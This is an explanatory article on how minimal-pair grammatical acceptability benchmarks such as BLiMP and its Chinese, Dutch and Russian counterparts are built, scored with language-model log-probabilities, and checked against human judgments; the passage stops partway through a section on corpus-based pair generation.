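# Minimal-Pair Benchmarks of Grammatical Acceptability: How They Are Built and Validated with Human Raters

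## Acceptability, grammaticality and the probability of a sentence

A minimal-pair benchmark tests whether a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Each item is a minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable to native speakers and the other not. The model gets the item right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out which parts of grammar a model has learned from its training text and to compare it with human speakers. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020), set the format for English, and benchmarks for Russian, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and other languages have followed.

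The method assumes that a sentence's probability is related to its acceptability. Because the relation is loose, the benchmarks compare sentences in pairs.

### Three properties of a sentence

Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to a native speaker. It is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it by asking people. Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of the language as a theory or grammar book states them. Nobody can observe it directly. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) treat grammaticality as a theoretical quantity and speakers' judgments as the main evidence for it. They note that plausibility and processing difficulty also affect those judgments.

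A sentence can therefore be grammatical without sounding acceptable, or the reverse. "The key the clerk the manager hired lost opened the safe" obeys the rules of English (the manager hired the clerk, the clerk lost the key, the key opened the safe), but it sounds terrible. "More people have been to Berlin than I have" sounds fine at first, but the first half counts people and the second half gives no other group to compare them with.

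Linguists have long disagreed about whether grammaticality comes in degrees. Lau and colleagues found graded judgments throughout their crowdsourced ratings and argued that grammatical knowledge could be probabilistic. Many theoretical linguists hold that grammaticality is categorical and that the gradations come from other factors, such as memory load. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, lean toward the categorical view because long sentences get lower ratings even when they are fully grammatical, while some syntactic violations lower ratings by more than length and other non-structural factors can explain. Lappin and Lau, in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, defended the graded view against a 2018 critique by Sprouse and colleagues. Minimal pairs can be used under either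 view, since they require only that one sentence be better than the other.

The probability of a sentence under a model is the chance that a sentence drawn at random from the model's distribution would be exactly that one. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so each gets a tiny share, however acceptable it is. Lau and colleagues give the example of a sentence from the British National Corpus that ends "their firepower was deadly". Native speakers gave it a mean rating of 3.69 out of 4, but it occurs only once among almost five million sentences, and a fresh corpus of the same size would be very unlikely to contain it. Probability also depends on word choice. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is less probable because "yak" is a much rarer word.

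The most famous case is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from 1957, which is grammatical although nobody would have had a reason to say it. (It was improbable when he coined it. Linguists have quoted it so often since that it makes a poor test sentence for a model trained on web text.)

### From tokens to a cut-off that fails

A language model of the usual kind works through a sentence from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To score a sentence, a researcher looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, does so at every position, and multiplies the results. The product is tiny, so in practice one adds logarithms:

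log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token N | tokens 1 to N−1)

This sum is the sentence log-probability. It is negative, and values nearer zero mean a more probable sentence. Each additional token adds a negative term, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones.

Lau and colleagues show that no probability threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. If the threshold is 0.01, at most 100 sentences can lie above it, because 101 of them would have a total probability greater than 1. A lower threshold admits more sentences, but always a finite number, and English has infinitely many grammatical sentences because it has no longest one. Language models also assign every string a probability above zero, so any ungrammatical string is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

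Even a rough threshold meant only for ordinary sentences, not for infinitely many, performed poorly when tested, including with corrections for length and word frequency. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets. They scored them with two models, the small GPT-2 and the far larger Llama-3-70B, using the raw log-probability and four adjusted versions of it. They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscores a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. No combination of model and formula got above 0.75. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, a value of 0.75 means that even the best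 cut-off misclassifies nearly a third of the sentences.

A better model would not necessarily do better here, because a model that has learned what people tend to write about should assign a very low probability to a grammatical sentence about an odd situation.

### Comparing two sentences

Comparing two similar sentences avoids this problem. If they share their length, topic and nearly all their words, the effects of those factors mostly cancel when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. Hu and colleagues formalize this intuition. In their account, the probability of a string depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the speaker put that message into words according to the grammar. If two strings have the same message, a difference in their probability reflects the grammar.

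On matched pairs, the same two models picked the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The area under the curve is equivalent to accuracy when grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are paired at random, so the gain over 0.75 is only about five percentage points.

Matching can also fail when the two sentences differ only slightly. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". The sentences differ by one letter, but people write about one moon far more often than about several.

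The basic scoring rule is short. A model gets a pair right if

log P(acceptable sentence) > log P(unacceptable sentence)

and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Take "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", the pair with which Warstadt and colleagues open their paper. The log-probabilities below are invented, and use natural logarithms.

| Token | The cats annoy Tim. | The cats annoys Tim. |
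|---|---|---|
| The | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| cats | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| annoy / annoys | −9.5 | −11.5 |
| Tim | −7.0 | −6.8 |
| . | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sum | −29.0 | −30.8 |

The first two tokens cancel. The wrong verb form lowers the unacceptable sentence's log probability by 2.0 relative to the acceptable one, and the name after it recovers 0.2 of that difference. The acceptable sentence therefore scores 1.8 higher, which makes it about six times as probable. The pair counts as correct, and it would count the same with a margin of 0.01 or 10. A log probability of −29.0 is hard to interpret alone, because it corresponds to about one chance in four trillion even though the sentence is ordinary.

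A model that guesses at random gets 50%, so 50% is the baseline for judging a score. A score well below 50% means that the model systematically picks the wrong sentence. Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. It scored 61.2% on BLiMP overall but only 36.9% on the pairs that test ellipsis. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall.

Some linguists, including Evelina Leivada and colleagues in 2024, reject the whole procedure. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a better or worse version of it, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from a human speaker. Hu and colleagues reply that if probability reflects both message and grammar, it should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are unpaired, so poor separation does not show that the model lacks the grammar.

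In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for the distinction in models' internal vectors rather than in probabilities. For each of 25 models, they subtracted the average vector for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones and used the resulting direction as a simple classifier. It separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that were not used to fit it and carried over to many other grammatical phenomena, and neither likelihood nor plausibility fully explained its success. This weakens the claim that models track only likelihood, but it does not settle how much of a benchmark score comes from grammar. Li and Kim describe the wider question as still under debate.

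### From linguists' examples to BLiMP

Linguists relied on acceptability judgments long before anyone tested machines on them. In 1957, Chomsky held that a grammar should generate all the strings that native speakers accept and no others. Syntacticians have argued from constructed examples ever since, marking the unacceptable ones with an asterisk.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied this kind of evidence to neural networks, testing only subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Using sentences from Wikipedia, they trained an LSTM, then the leading type of network for text, to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural, and it was wrong in 0.83% of cases. An LSTM trained only to predict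 the next word was wrong in 6.78%, and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, where several misleading nouns stood between subject and verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn such dependencies. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, ran the same test and found that LSTMs do learn them if they have enough capacity.

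Comparing "are" with "is" works only when a single word makes the sentence bad and the words before it are enough to show this. "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the problem is the combination of "most" and "ever", and the word that differs between the two sentences comes before "ever". Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore compared the probabilities of whole sentences, following the rule given above. They built about 350,000 pairs from templates, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items, which are words like "ever" that (roughly) need a negation.

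*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) covers much more of English than these three phenomena. It introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which contains 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature, most of them labelled with the judgment printed in the original source. Because the sentences are not paired, a model has to classify each one as acceptable or unacceptable, and there is no agreed way to convert a sentence's probability into that judgment. Researchers therefore have to train a classifier on part of CoLA first, which makes it unclear how much of a good result comes from the language model's earlier training and how much from the classifier's training on the labels.

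BLiMP offers much of CoLA's breadth and needs no classifier. It has 67 paradigms, each a set of 1,000 pairs that test the same single contrast, which makes 67,000 pairs in all; scripts generated them from templates that linguists wrote. The paradigms fall into 12 phenomena, or broader areas of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues took frequent treatment in textbooks as a rough sign that a phenomenon belongs to the core of English, and kept to contrasts that two sentences of equal length could show. Four of the 12 look like this:

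| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Acceptable | Unacceptable | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | The pronoun does not match "girls" |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | "Ever" has no negation to depend on |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | "Which" has moved to the front without its noun |
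| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | "Boast" does not allow a person as its object |

The GitHub repository *BLiMP*, by alexwarstadt, has one file per paradigm and one sentence pair per line, in the fields "sentence_good" and "sentence_bad". These names record the intended label, meaning the authors' decision about which sentence is acceptable. Other fields give the paradigm, the phenomenon and the branch of linguistics, which is morphology, syntax, semantics or the syntax-semantics interface. According to a note from August 2021, the journal version misreports some results. The model scores quoted above come from the corrected copy that the note refers to.

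Overall accuracy is a plain average over all 67,000 pairs, so phenomena with more paradigms count for more. Argument structure, which concerns the subjects and objects that a verb allows, has nine paradigms and makes up about 13% of the average, while ellipsis has two and makes up about 3%.

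## What makes a pair minimal

A correct answer on a pair is evidence about grammar only if the two sentences match in everything else that affects probability, including length, word frequency and plausibility. The message, or what the sentence would tell a listener, is the hardest to match because changing even one word usually changes it.

Hu and colleagues give an example of a pair that does not isolate grammaticality. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but "he" is a far more common word than "Cordelia". A model could assign a higher probability to the second sentence for that reason alone, even if it has learned that "herself" cannot refer to "he".

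### Why the message cancels out

Most papers that use minimal pairs justify them in a sentence or two. Hu and colleagues offer a formal argument, which starts from how text comes about. Someone has a message m and puts it into words, either according to the grammar (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is the sum over all the ways it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), over all messages m and both values of g

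Here P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message m, P(g | m) is the probability that they do so with grammaticality g (with an error or without one), and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is exactly s. The argument needs five assumptions, slightly simplified here.

1. Each message has one grammatical wording, and each grammatical sentence has one message. Taken literally this is false: "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event. Hu and colleagues get round this by treating the choice of wording as part of the message.
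2. Errors are rare. Their probability is a small number, ε.
3. The error rate varies much less from message to message than the probability of the messages does.
4. Errors are small, so an ungrammatical version stays close to the correct one. If K different errors are possible, any particular one has a probability of about ε/K.
5. Other messages do not swamp the intended one. A writer aiming at some different sentence could produce either member of the pair by mistake, and this must contribute little to the acceptable sentence and a roughly constant share to the unacceptable one.

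The acceptable sentence then has about the same probability as its message, P(m). The unacceptable one requires the same message and one particular error, so in the simplest case its probability is about P(m) × ε/K. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log P(acceptable) − log P(unacceptable) ≈ log P(m) − [log P(m) + log(ε/K)] = log(K/ε)

and the message has dropped out. Suppose that writers make an error in one sentence out of 100, and that ten different errors are possible. The acceptable sentence is then about 1,000 times as probable as its partner, whether the pair is about cats or yaks.

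The same arithmetic explains why GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge". The ungrammatical string is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". With the invented figures above, it becomes more probable than "The moons emerge" once people write about one moon roughly 1,000 times as often as about several. The two sentences are one error apart, so they count as a minimal pair in Hu and colleagues' example, but the fifth assumption fails.

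All this applies to text that people write. It also applies to a language model if the model has learned the same distribution reasonably accurately, which Hu and colleagues assume for the models they tested.

### How well the argument holds up

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two models per language. The first was that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be positively correlated across pairs, because both depend on the message. They were strongly correlated in all five benchmarks used for this test. The correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning, which Hu and colleagues estimated from the distance between vectors that a separate model produced for each sentence. The correlation rules out the idea that probability tracks grammaticality alone,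 but it only weakly supports the theory, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would get similar scores even from a model based only on word frequencies.

The second prediction is that if people and models respond to the same error, pairs with a large gap in acceptability should also have a large gap in log-probability. Hu and colleagues used existing 7-point ratings of single sentences from 1,883 English pairs and 213 Chinese pairs, and dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. The two gaps correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation generally fell as the two sentences' meanings diverged, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this. This is better evidence than the first test, since word frequencies alone give little reason to expect a match with people's ratings.

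The third prediction is the poor separation of unpaired sentences described earlier. A model that had learned no grammar would also separate them poorly, so this result is mainly useful for answering an objection.

### Judging a sentence on its own

Hu and colleagues quote an objection by Leivada and colleagues that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. Leivada and colleagues add that if probability did reveal grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. They also consider it unfair to compare people's judgments of isolated sentences with models' preferences within pairs.

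On the threshold, the formal argument gives a direct answer. Take a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one with unrelated messages. The grammatical one has the higher probability only if

log P(its message) − log P(the other message) > log ε − log K

With the figures used above, a grammatical sentence gets a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if its message is more than 1,000 times rarer. Messages differ in probability by far more than that, so the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap heavily even if the model penalizes every error.

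Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test should suit whoever takes it. They argue that asking a model outright whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates its knowledge of grammar, because the question also tests whether it has learned what "grammatical" means. Newer results in *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) complicate that claim. The study showed models one sentence at a time, asked whether it was acceptable, and checked whether "Yes" was more probable for the better sentence of each pair. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, scored 85.9% this way and 76.6% with sentence log-probabilities. The smallest Gemma model in the study scored near chance when asked.

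The objection is still partly right, because people can to some extent tell odd sentences from ungrammatical ones when they see a single sentence, and a raw probability does not separate the two. Hu and colleagues' model of human ratings contains both a plausibility term and an error term, and their weights may differ from those in a log-probability. If people give errors more weight, they will judge the grammaticality of single sentences better than a language model's probabilities do. That difference would come from how probability combines plausibility and grammaticality, so it would not show whether the model has the grammatical information. Li and Kim's classifier, which worked on the internal vectors of single sentences, suggests that many models do have it.

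### An English and a Dutch standard

Benchmark builders cannot measure a sentence's message directly, so they set rules about its words. In BLiMP, the two sentences in a pair must have equal length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Warstadt and colleagues count length in entries of their own word list, where "visit" and "drop by" are one entry each, so a few pairs differ in their number of words. Whether the acceptable or the unacceptable sentence has more words is generally random. Warstadt and colleagues accept some implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", because they consider both sentences in such a pair equally implausible.

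A stricter rule comes from the Dutch benchmark by Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025), in *BLiMP-NL*. It depends on the critical region, the word or words at which the unacceptable sentence becomes unacceptable. For each paradigm, they required that

1. the critical region contains the same words in both sentences, though the order may differ;
2. at least one word directly before it is also the same;
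3. the number of words before it differs by one at most.

Of more than 200 candidate paradigms from a multi-volume description of Dutch syntax, 84 met all the conditions. The difference between the benchmarks can be seen in two pairs, one from each, that test whether a reflexive pronoun matches the subject.

| | BLiMP | BLiMP-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Many girls insulted **themselves**. | Ik bekijk de foto van **mezelf** in de kamer. ("I look at the photo of myself in the room.") |
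| Unacceptable | Many girls insulted **herself**. | Wij bekijken de foto van **mezelf** in de kamer. ("We look at the photo of myself in the room.") |
| What differs | The critical word | The subject and verb before it |

The English pair has two different critical words, "themselves" and "herself", in the same context. They are not equally common, so a model's preference for one may have nothing to do with "girls". In the Dutch pair, the critical word is "mezelf" in both sentences, so only the context can make it more or less probable.

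The Dutch rule removes this confound only for scores at the critical region. A score for the whole sentence also includes "Ik bekijk" and "Wij bekijken", and "ik" is more common than "wij", which favors the acceptable sentence for a reason unrelated to grammar.

The second condition matters mainly for human readers. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues also measured how long people took to read each word, and a difficult word often slows down reading of the next one as well. If the word before the critical region differed, a delay at the critical region could come from that earlier word. BLiMP's pair "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" would fail this condition. The second sentence becomes ungrammatical at "Mark", which both sentences share, but the verbs just before it differ.

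Some BLiMP paradigms keep the critical word constant, and comparing two paradigms about "ever" hints at how much this can matter. In one, both sentences contain "ever", and GPT-2 chose the intended sentence in 100% of pairs, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" over "Even Bill would ever complain". In the other, the critical word changes, as in "Even these trucks have often slowed" and "Even these trucks have ever slowed". GPT-2 chose the intended sentence in only 55% of these pairs, while 83% of individual human judgments matched the intended label. The paradigms differ in other ways too, so word frequency may not fully explain the gap.

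### Where matching falls short

Matching controls for what two sentences have in common, but not for a superficial cue that separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences throughout a paradigm. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found many such cues in BLiMP. Sentences from one template have much the same structure. In four of the six paradigms for subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun, without any notion of a subject.

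To show how well simple cues work, they wrote a rule for each of the 67 paradigms, based on things like the position of a word or the presence of an ending. The rules averaged 84.35% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2, and got every pair right in 14 paradigms. They also trained two 5-gram models on transcripts of speech to and by children, one on the words and one on the parts of speech. On about a third of the paradigms, at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same transcripts.

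This shows that a high score is possible without any knowledge of sentence structure, although the people who wrote the rules had the right answers to work from, which a language model doesn't have. Warstadt and colleagues' much larger 5-gram model scored 61.2%, which suggests that local word statistics alone are not enough to do well across the whole benchmark. The criticism still holds for individual paradigms, and a high score on agreement between neighboring words is weak evidence that a model has learned syntax.

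Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset instead, which has 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, each with eight plausible, handwritten sentences. It is more varied, but Hu and colleagues object that pairs from such sources can be poorly matched, which risks underestimating the models. In a collection from the same journal, they found a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck paired with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Examples from the literature tend to be more varied than pairs built from templates but less closely matched.

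Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also doubt that implausibility cancels out, since a strange meaning might interact with the grammatical contrast. White and Arase's study bears on both this question and word frequency. They rebuilt all 67 BLiMP paradigms at three frequency levels, with 1,000 pairs per paradigm at each level. The nouns, verbs and adjectives occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words at the top level and roughly 0.02 to 0.16 times per million at the bottom. The bottom level includes sentences like "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" (a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun).

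Rare words made sentences much less probable but had little effect on which sentence in a pair was more probable. From the top level to the bottom, the seven base models (models without training to follow instructions) lost between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. Unfamiliar combinations of words also had little effect. In original BLiMP, 9.3% of closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English. At the bottom level, 86.3% never occur, yet average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower. Overall, matching cancels most of the effect of frequency and plausibility on these models.

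The average hides large changes in particular paradigms. These figures are means over six of the base models, using sentence log-probabilities:

| What the paradigm tests | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which verbs allow a passive with "by" | 79.9% | −14.1 |
| Which noun a reflexive can refer to | 65.3% | −9.9 |
| Which verbs allow a passive without "by" | 81.3% | −9.6 |
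| Gender of reflexives | 97.4% | −7.5 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 65.5% | +9.1 |

Rare words lower accuracy when the right answer depends on knowing a particular word. Preferring "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally does not. Rare words do less harm in pairs that test agreement, because agreement is visible in the word endings. They can even help there, because common words sometimes have misleading associations.

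People struggled with some of the same pairs. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs from 12 paradigms. In the paradigms chosen because models declined on them, the annotators answered "cannot decide" in 15.6% of cases with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones, and not knowing a word was more often the reason when the words were rare. When they did decide, they picked the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three annotators agreed with the intended label, which reduced the models' decline on these paradigms from 6.7 points to 4.2 with the yes/no question. Faulty or obscure pairs therefore account for part of the decline, though three annotators and 12 paradigms allow only a rough estimate of how much.

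Benchmark authors usually measure length in words, but models process text as tokens, and rare words tend to split into more tokens. White and Arase matched pairs on token counts and still found the overall decline, so token length does not explain their result. The mismatch could matter more in a language such as Turkish, which builds long words out of suffixes ("evlerinizden" means "from your houses"). Replacing one form of a Turkish word with another can change the number of meaningful parts and tokens in a sentence without changing the number of words. Corrections for length, such as SLOR, therefore need to measure it in the right units.

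### Why one paradigm is not enough

A model can choose the right sentence in a well-matched pair because of a bias unrelated to the pair's grammatical contrast. BLiMP's paradigms on filler-gap dependencies are an example. In "Nina has learned who most men sound like", the word "who" is the filler, and the gap is the empty position after "like", where a name could stand. A clause with "who" or "what" must have a gap, and a clause with "that" must not. Four paradigms test this rule. The sentence with "who" or "what" is correct in two of them, and the sentence with "that" is correct in the other two. The last column gives individual agreement, the share of individual human judgments that match the intended label.

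| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle finds out **that** many organizations have alarmed Chad. | … **who** many organizations have alarmed Chad. | 83% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Christina forgot **that** all plays that win worry Dana. | … **who** all plays that win worry Dana. | 81% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Nina has learned **who** most men sound like. | … **that** most men sound like. | 18% | 43% | 56% | 77% |
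| Martin did find out **what** every cashier that shouldn't drink wore. | … **that** every cashier that shouldn't drink wore. | 20% | 14% | 56% | 75% |

The models do well when the unacceptable sentence lacks a gap it needs, and badly when it has a gap it should not have. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the LSTM had mastered the rule. A model that always preferred "that" would produce the same pattern: full marks in the first two rows and none in the last two. The 5-gram model comes close to this, and its average over the four paradigms is 50.5%, about what guessing would give. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the models' success in the first two paradigms does not clearly rest on a general rule linking fillers to gaps, and that claims about any grammatical concept need several paradigms. (These are models from 2020 or earlier, and people found the last two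 paradigms harder as well.)

The opposed paradigms are useful because a constant preference for "that" helps a model on one and hurts it equally on the other. A factorial design applies the same idea within a single item. Warstadt and colleagues recommend it for islands, which are structures that a question word cannot move out of. The design independently varies whether the sentence contains an island and whether a question word has moved out of the embedded clause, so each item has four sentences. The log-probabilities here are invented.

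| | Nothing moves out of the embedded clause | "What" moves out of the embedded clause |
|---|---|---|
| No island | Who thinks that Ann sold the car? (−24) | What does Tom think that Ann sold? (−27) |
| Island | Who wonders whether Ann sold the car? (−26) | What does Tom wonder whether Ann sold? (−34) |

Moving "what" lowers the score by 3 when there is no island and by 8 when there is one. The difference, 5, is the island effect. A single pair made from the two sentences on the right would show a gap of 7, but 2 of that comes from "wonder whether" being less probable than "think that", which is the gap between the two sentences on the left. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point to the same kind of extra drop in human ratings, which they call "super-additive" and take as evidence that the constraint is part of the grammar.

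The calculation requires the size of each difference, but BLiMP's accuracy score records only the direction. Warstadt and colleagues therefore say forced-choice results cannot support strong conclusions about how models represent these dependencies.

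## How the sentence pairs are produced

Half of BLiMP's 134,000 sentences are unacceptable, each in one specific way. Such sentences are hard to find in ordinary text, because writers seldom make exactly the error a linguist wants to test, and when they do, the correct version is usually missing. Most benchmark builders therefore create the unacceptable sentences themselves, by filling templates with words or by introducing errors into sentences from a corpus. The Japanese benchmark uses judgments that linguists had already published. The Dutch and Romanian ones start from a few hand-written pairs and use a language model to write the rest.

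### BLiMP's templates

A template lists the phrases of both sentences in order, with conditions on the words that can fill each position. Warstadt and colleagues could use only textbook topics that suited this format, and they had to narrow some of them considerably. For example, ellipsis means leaving out words that the listener can supply. This normally shortens a sentence, which would break the rule that both sentences in a pair have the same length. BLiMP therefore tests only a special case, in which a noun is missing after a word like "few". It pairs the acceptable sentence "Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few" with the unacceptable "Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important".

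The words come from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries, each annotated for form, syntax and meaning, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a verb takes an object. The script can use these annotations to follow selectional restrictions, which are limits on what kinds of words can go with a given word. For example, the subject of "drink" normally has to be alive.

For the pair "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", the procedure is roughly this:

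1. The template calls for a verb phrase of any kind, so the script draws a verb from the whole vocabulary, here "tip over".
2. The script adds whatever that verb requires. "Tip over" needs only a subject, here "the truck". Another verb might need an object or an entire clause.
3. The script puts an ordinary adverb, "clearly", into one copy of the sentence and "ever" into the other.
4. It saves both sentences with the intended label and starts again, until the paradigm has 1,000 pairs.

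Because the label comes from the template, nobody has to judge the pairs one by one. But a single mistake in a template or an annotation can spoil hundreds of pairs.

The second step makes the sentences more varied than a fixed pattern would. BLiMP's verbs combine with objects, clauses and other phrases in 11 ways, and its vocabulary is at least 15 times as large as the one Marvin and Linzen used in 2018. Where they could, Warstadt and colleagues also wrote complementary templates for the same rule. One paradigm contrasts "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and another contrasts it with "Rachelle had bought those chair", so the error is sometimes in the noun and sometimes in the word before it.

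Templates tend to produce implausible sentences because the annotations describe broad classes of words and contain few facts about the world. They don't rule out "Sam ran around some glaciers", which Warstadt and colleagues tolerate because the other sentence in the pair is just as implausible. That reasoning fails if the change meant to make a sentence ungrammatical also changes its plausibility.

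### Templates in Chinese

That problem affected the first large Chinese benchmark. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CLiMP*, translated BLiMP's vocabulary and added Chinese items such as classifiers, which stand between a number and a noun like "head" in "three head of cattle". The result had 3,456 words with 84 features. From a grammar book they chose nine phenomena and wrote templates for 16 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each. One paradigm tests the *ba* construction, which moves the object in front of the verb:

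- Acceptable: *Wang Xin **ba** zixingche reng le* ("Wang Xin threw away the bike")
- Unacceptable: *Wang Xin **bei** zixingche reng le* ("Wang Xin was thrown away by the bike")

The word *bei* marks a passive. The second sentence is a well-formed passive with an absurd meaning, so a model could get this pair right by using information about bicycles rather than grammar.

In *SLING*, Song, Krishna and colleagues (2022) checked the first 50 *ba* pairs in CLiMP. Six had the wrong label, at least nine consisted of two acceptable sentences, and four made no sense. In one mislabelled pair, the sentence labelled acceptable means "The report relocated the university" and the one labelled unacceptable means "The report was relocated by the university". SLING is a rival benchmark, but anyone who reads Chinese can check the examples, and CLiMP's own annotators agreed with the label less often on *ba*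 than on any other phenomenon. Song and colleagues attribute the problems mainly to CLiMP's vocabulary, which has no information about who can do what to whom.

Translating BLiMP's word list into Chinese also caused problems. BLiMP lists six forms of "buy", which differ in tense, number and so on. Chinese verbs do not inflect, so the translated list contains *mai* ("buy") several times, with or without separate markers. After Song and colleagues removed the repetitions, 1,272 words remained, 230 of them names. The names are a problem in pairs that test whether "himself" or "herself" matches the subject, because some Chinese names, such as Ye Zi, can belong to a man or a woman.

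Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, kept the templates but wrote a new vocabulary. Eight Chinese linguists collected contrasts from a textbook of Chinese syntax, from journal articles and from those BLiMP paradigms that have a Chinese counterpart. In about two months they produced templates and words for 118 paradigms, with 300 pairs each. They worked in a web interface that requires no programming. For each position in a sentence, the linguist chooses one of four kinds of rule:

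- any word with certain features, such as a noun;
- a fixed expression;
- a word that agrees, or deliberately disagrees, with another position;
- a ready-made phrase, such as "don't like" or "like very much".

The pair 王先生非常喜欢他自己 ("Mr. Wang likes himself very much") and 王先生非常喜欢她自己 ("… herself …") uses all four. The pronoun must match "Mr. Wang" in gender in the first sentence and must not match in the second, while 自己 ("self") is fixed. (他 and 她 are both pronounced *tā*, so this error exists only in writing.)

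Unlike BLiMP, ZhoBLiMP includes pairs of unequal length. For example, "Anyone can go" needs the particle *dou* in Chinese, and the unacceptable version omits it. Allowing unequal lengths lets the benchmark cover more of the grammar, but it gives the shorter sentence an advantage in raw log-probability, which Liu and colleagues have to correct for.

Template sentences remain repetitive even with better vocabulary. The Russian part of CLAMS, an older set of agreement pairs in five languages, is the extreme case. Its roughly 40,000 acceptable sentences contain only 126 different tokens and 70 sentence structures, according to Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) in *RuBLiMP*. They also judged 20% of the Russian pairs implausible and found that another 15% did not isolate the intended contrast.

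### Adding errors to real sentences

A corpus offers far more variety. Linzen and colleagues had already used Wikipedia sentences in 2016, but only for subject-verb agreement, where changing the verb is enough to create the error. A broader benchmark needs a different edit for each rule, and the script that makes the edits needs information about each sentence's structure to put the error in the right place.

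SLING's method falls between filling templates and editing existing sentences. Song and colleagues started from the Chinese Treebank 9.0, which contains 132,080 sentences whose structure linguists had annotated by hand. For the paradigms on classifiers, they extracted every phrase that contains a classifier and a noun, and listed the classifiers that occur with each noun. A template then combines a number, a classifier and a noun. In the acceptable phrase *yi ming tielu jingcha* ("a railway policeman"), the classifier *ming* comes from the noun's list. In the unacceptable *yi tiao tielu jingcha*, the script drew *tiao* at random from the classifiers not on that list.

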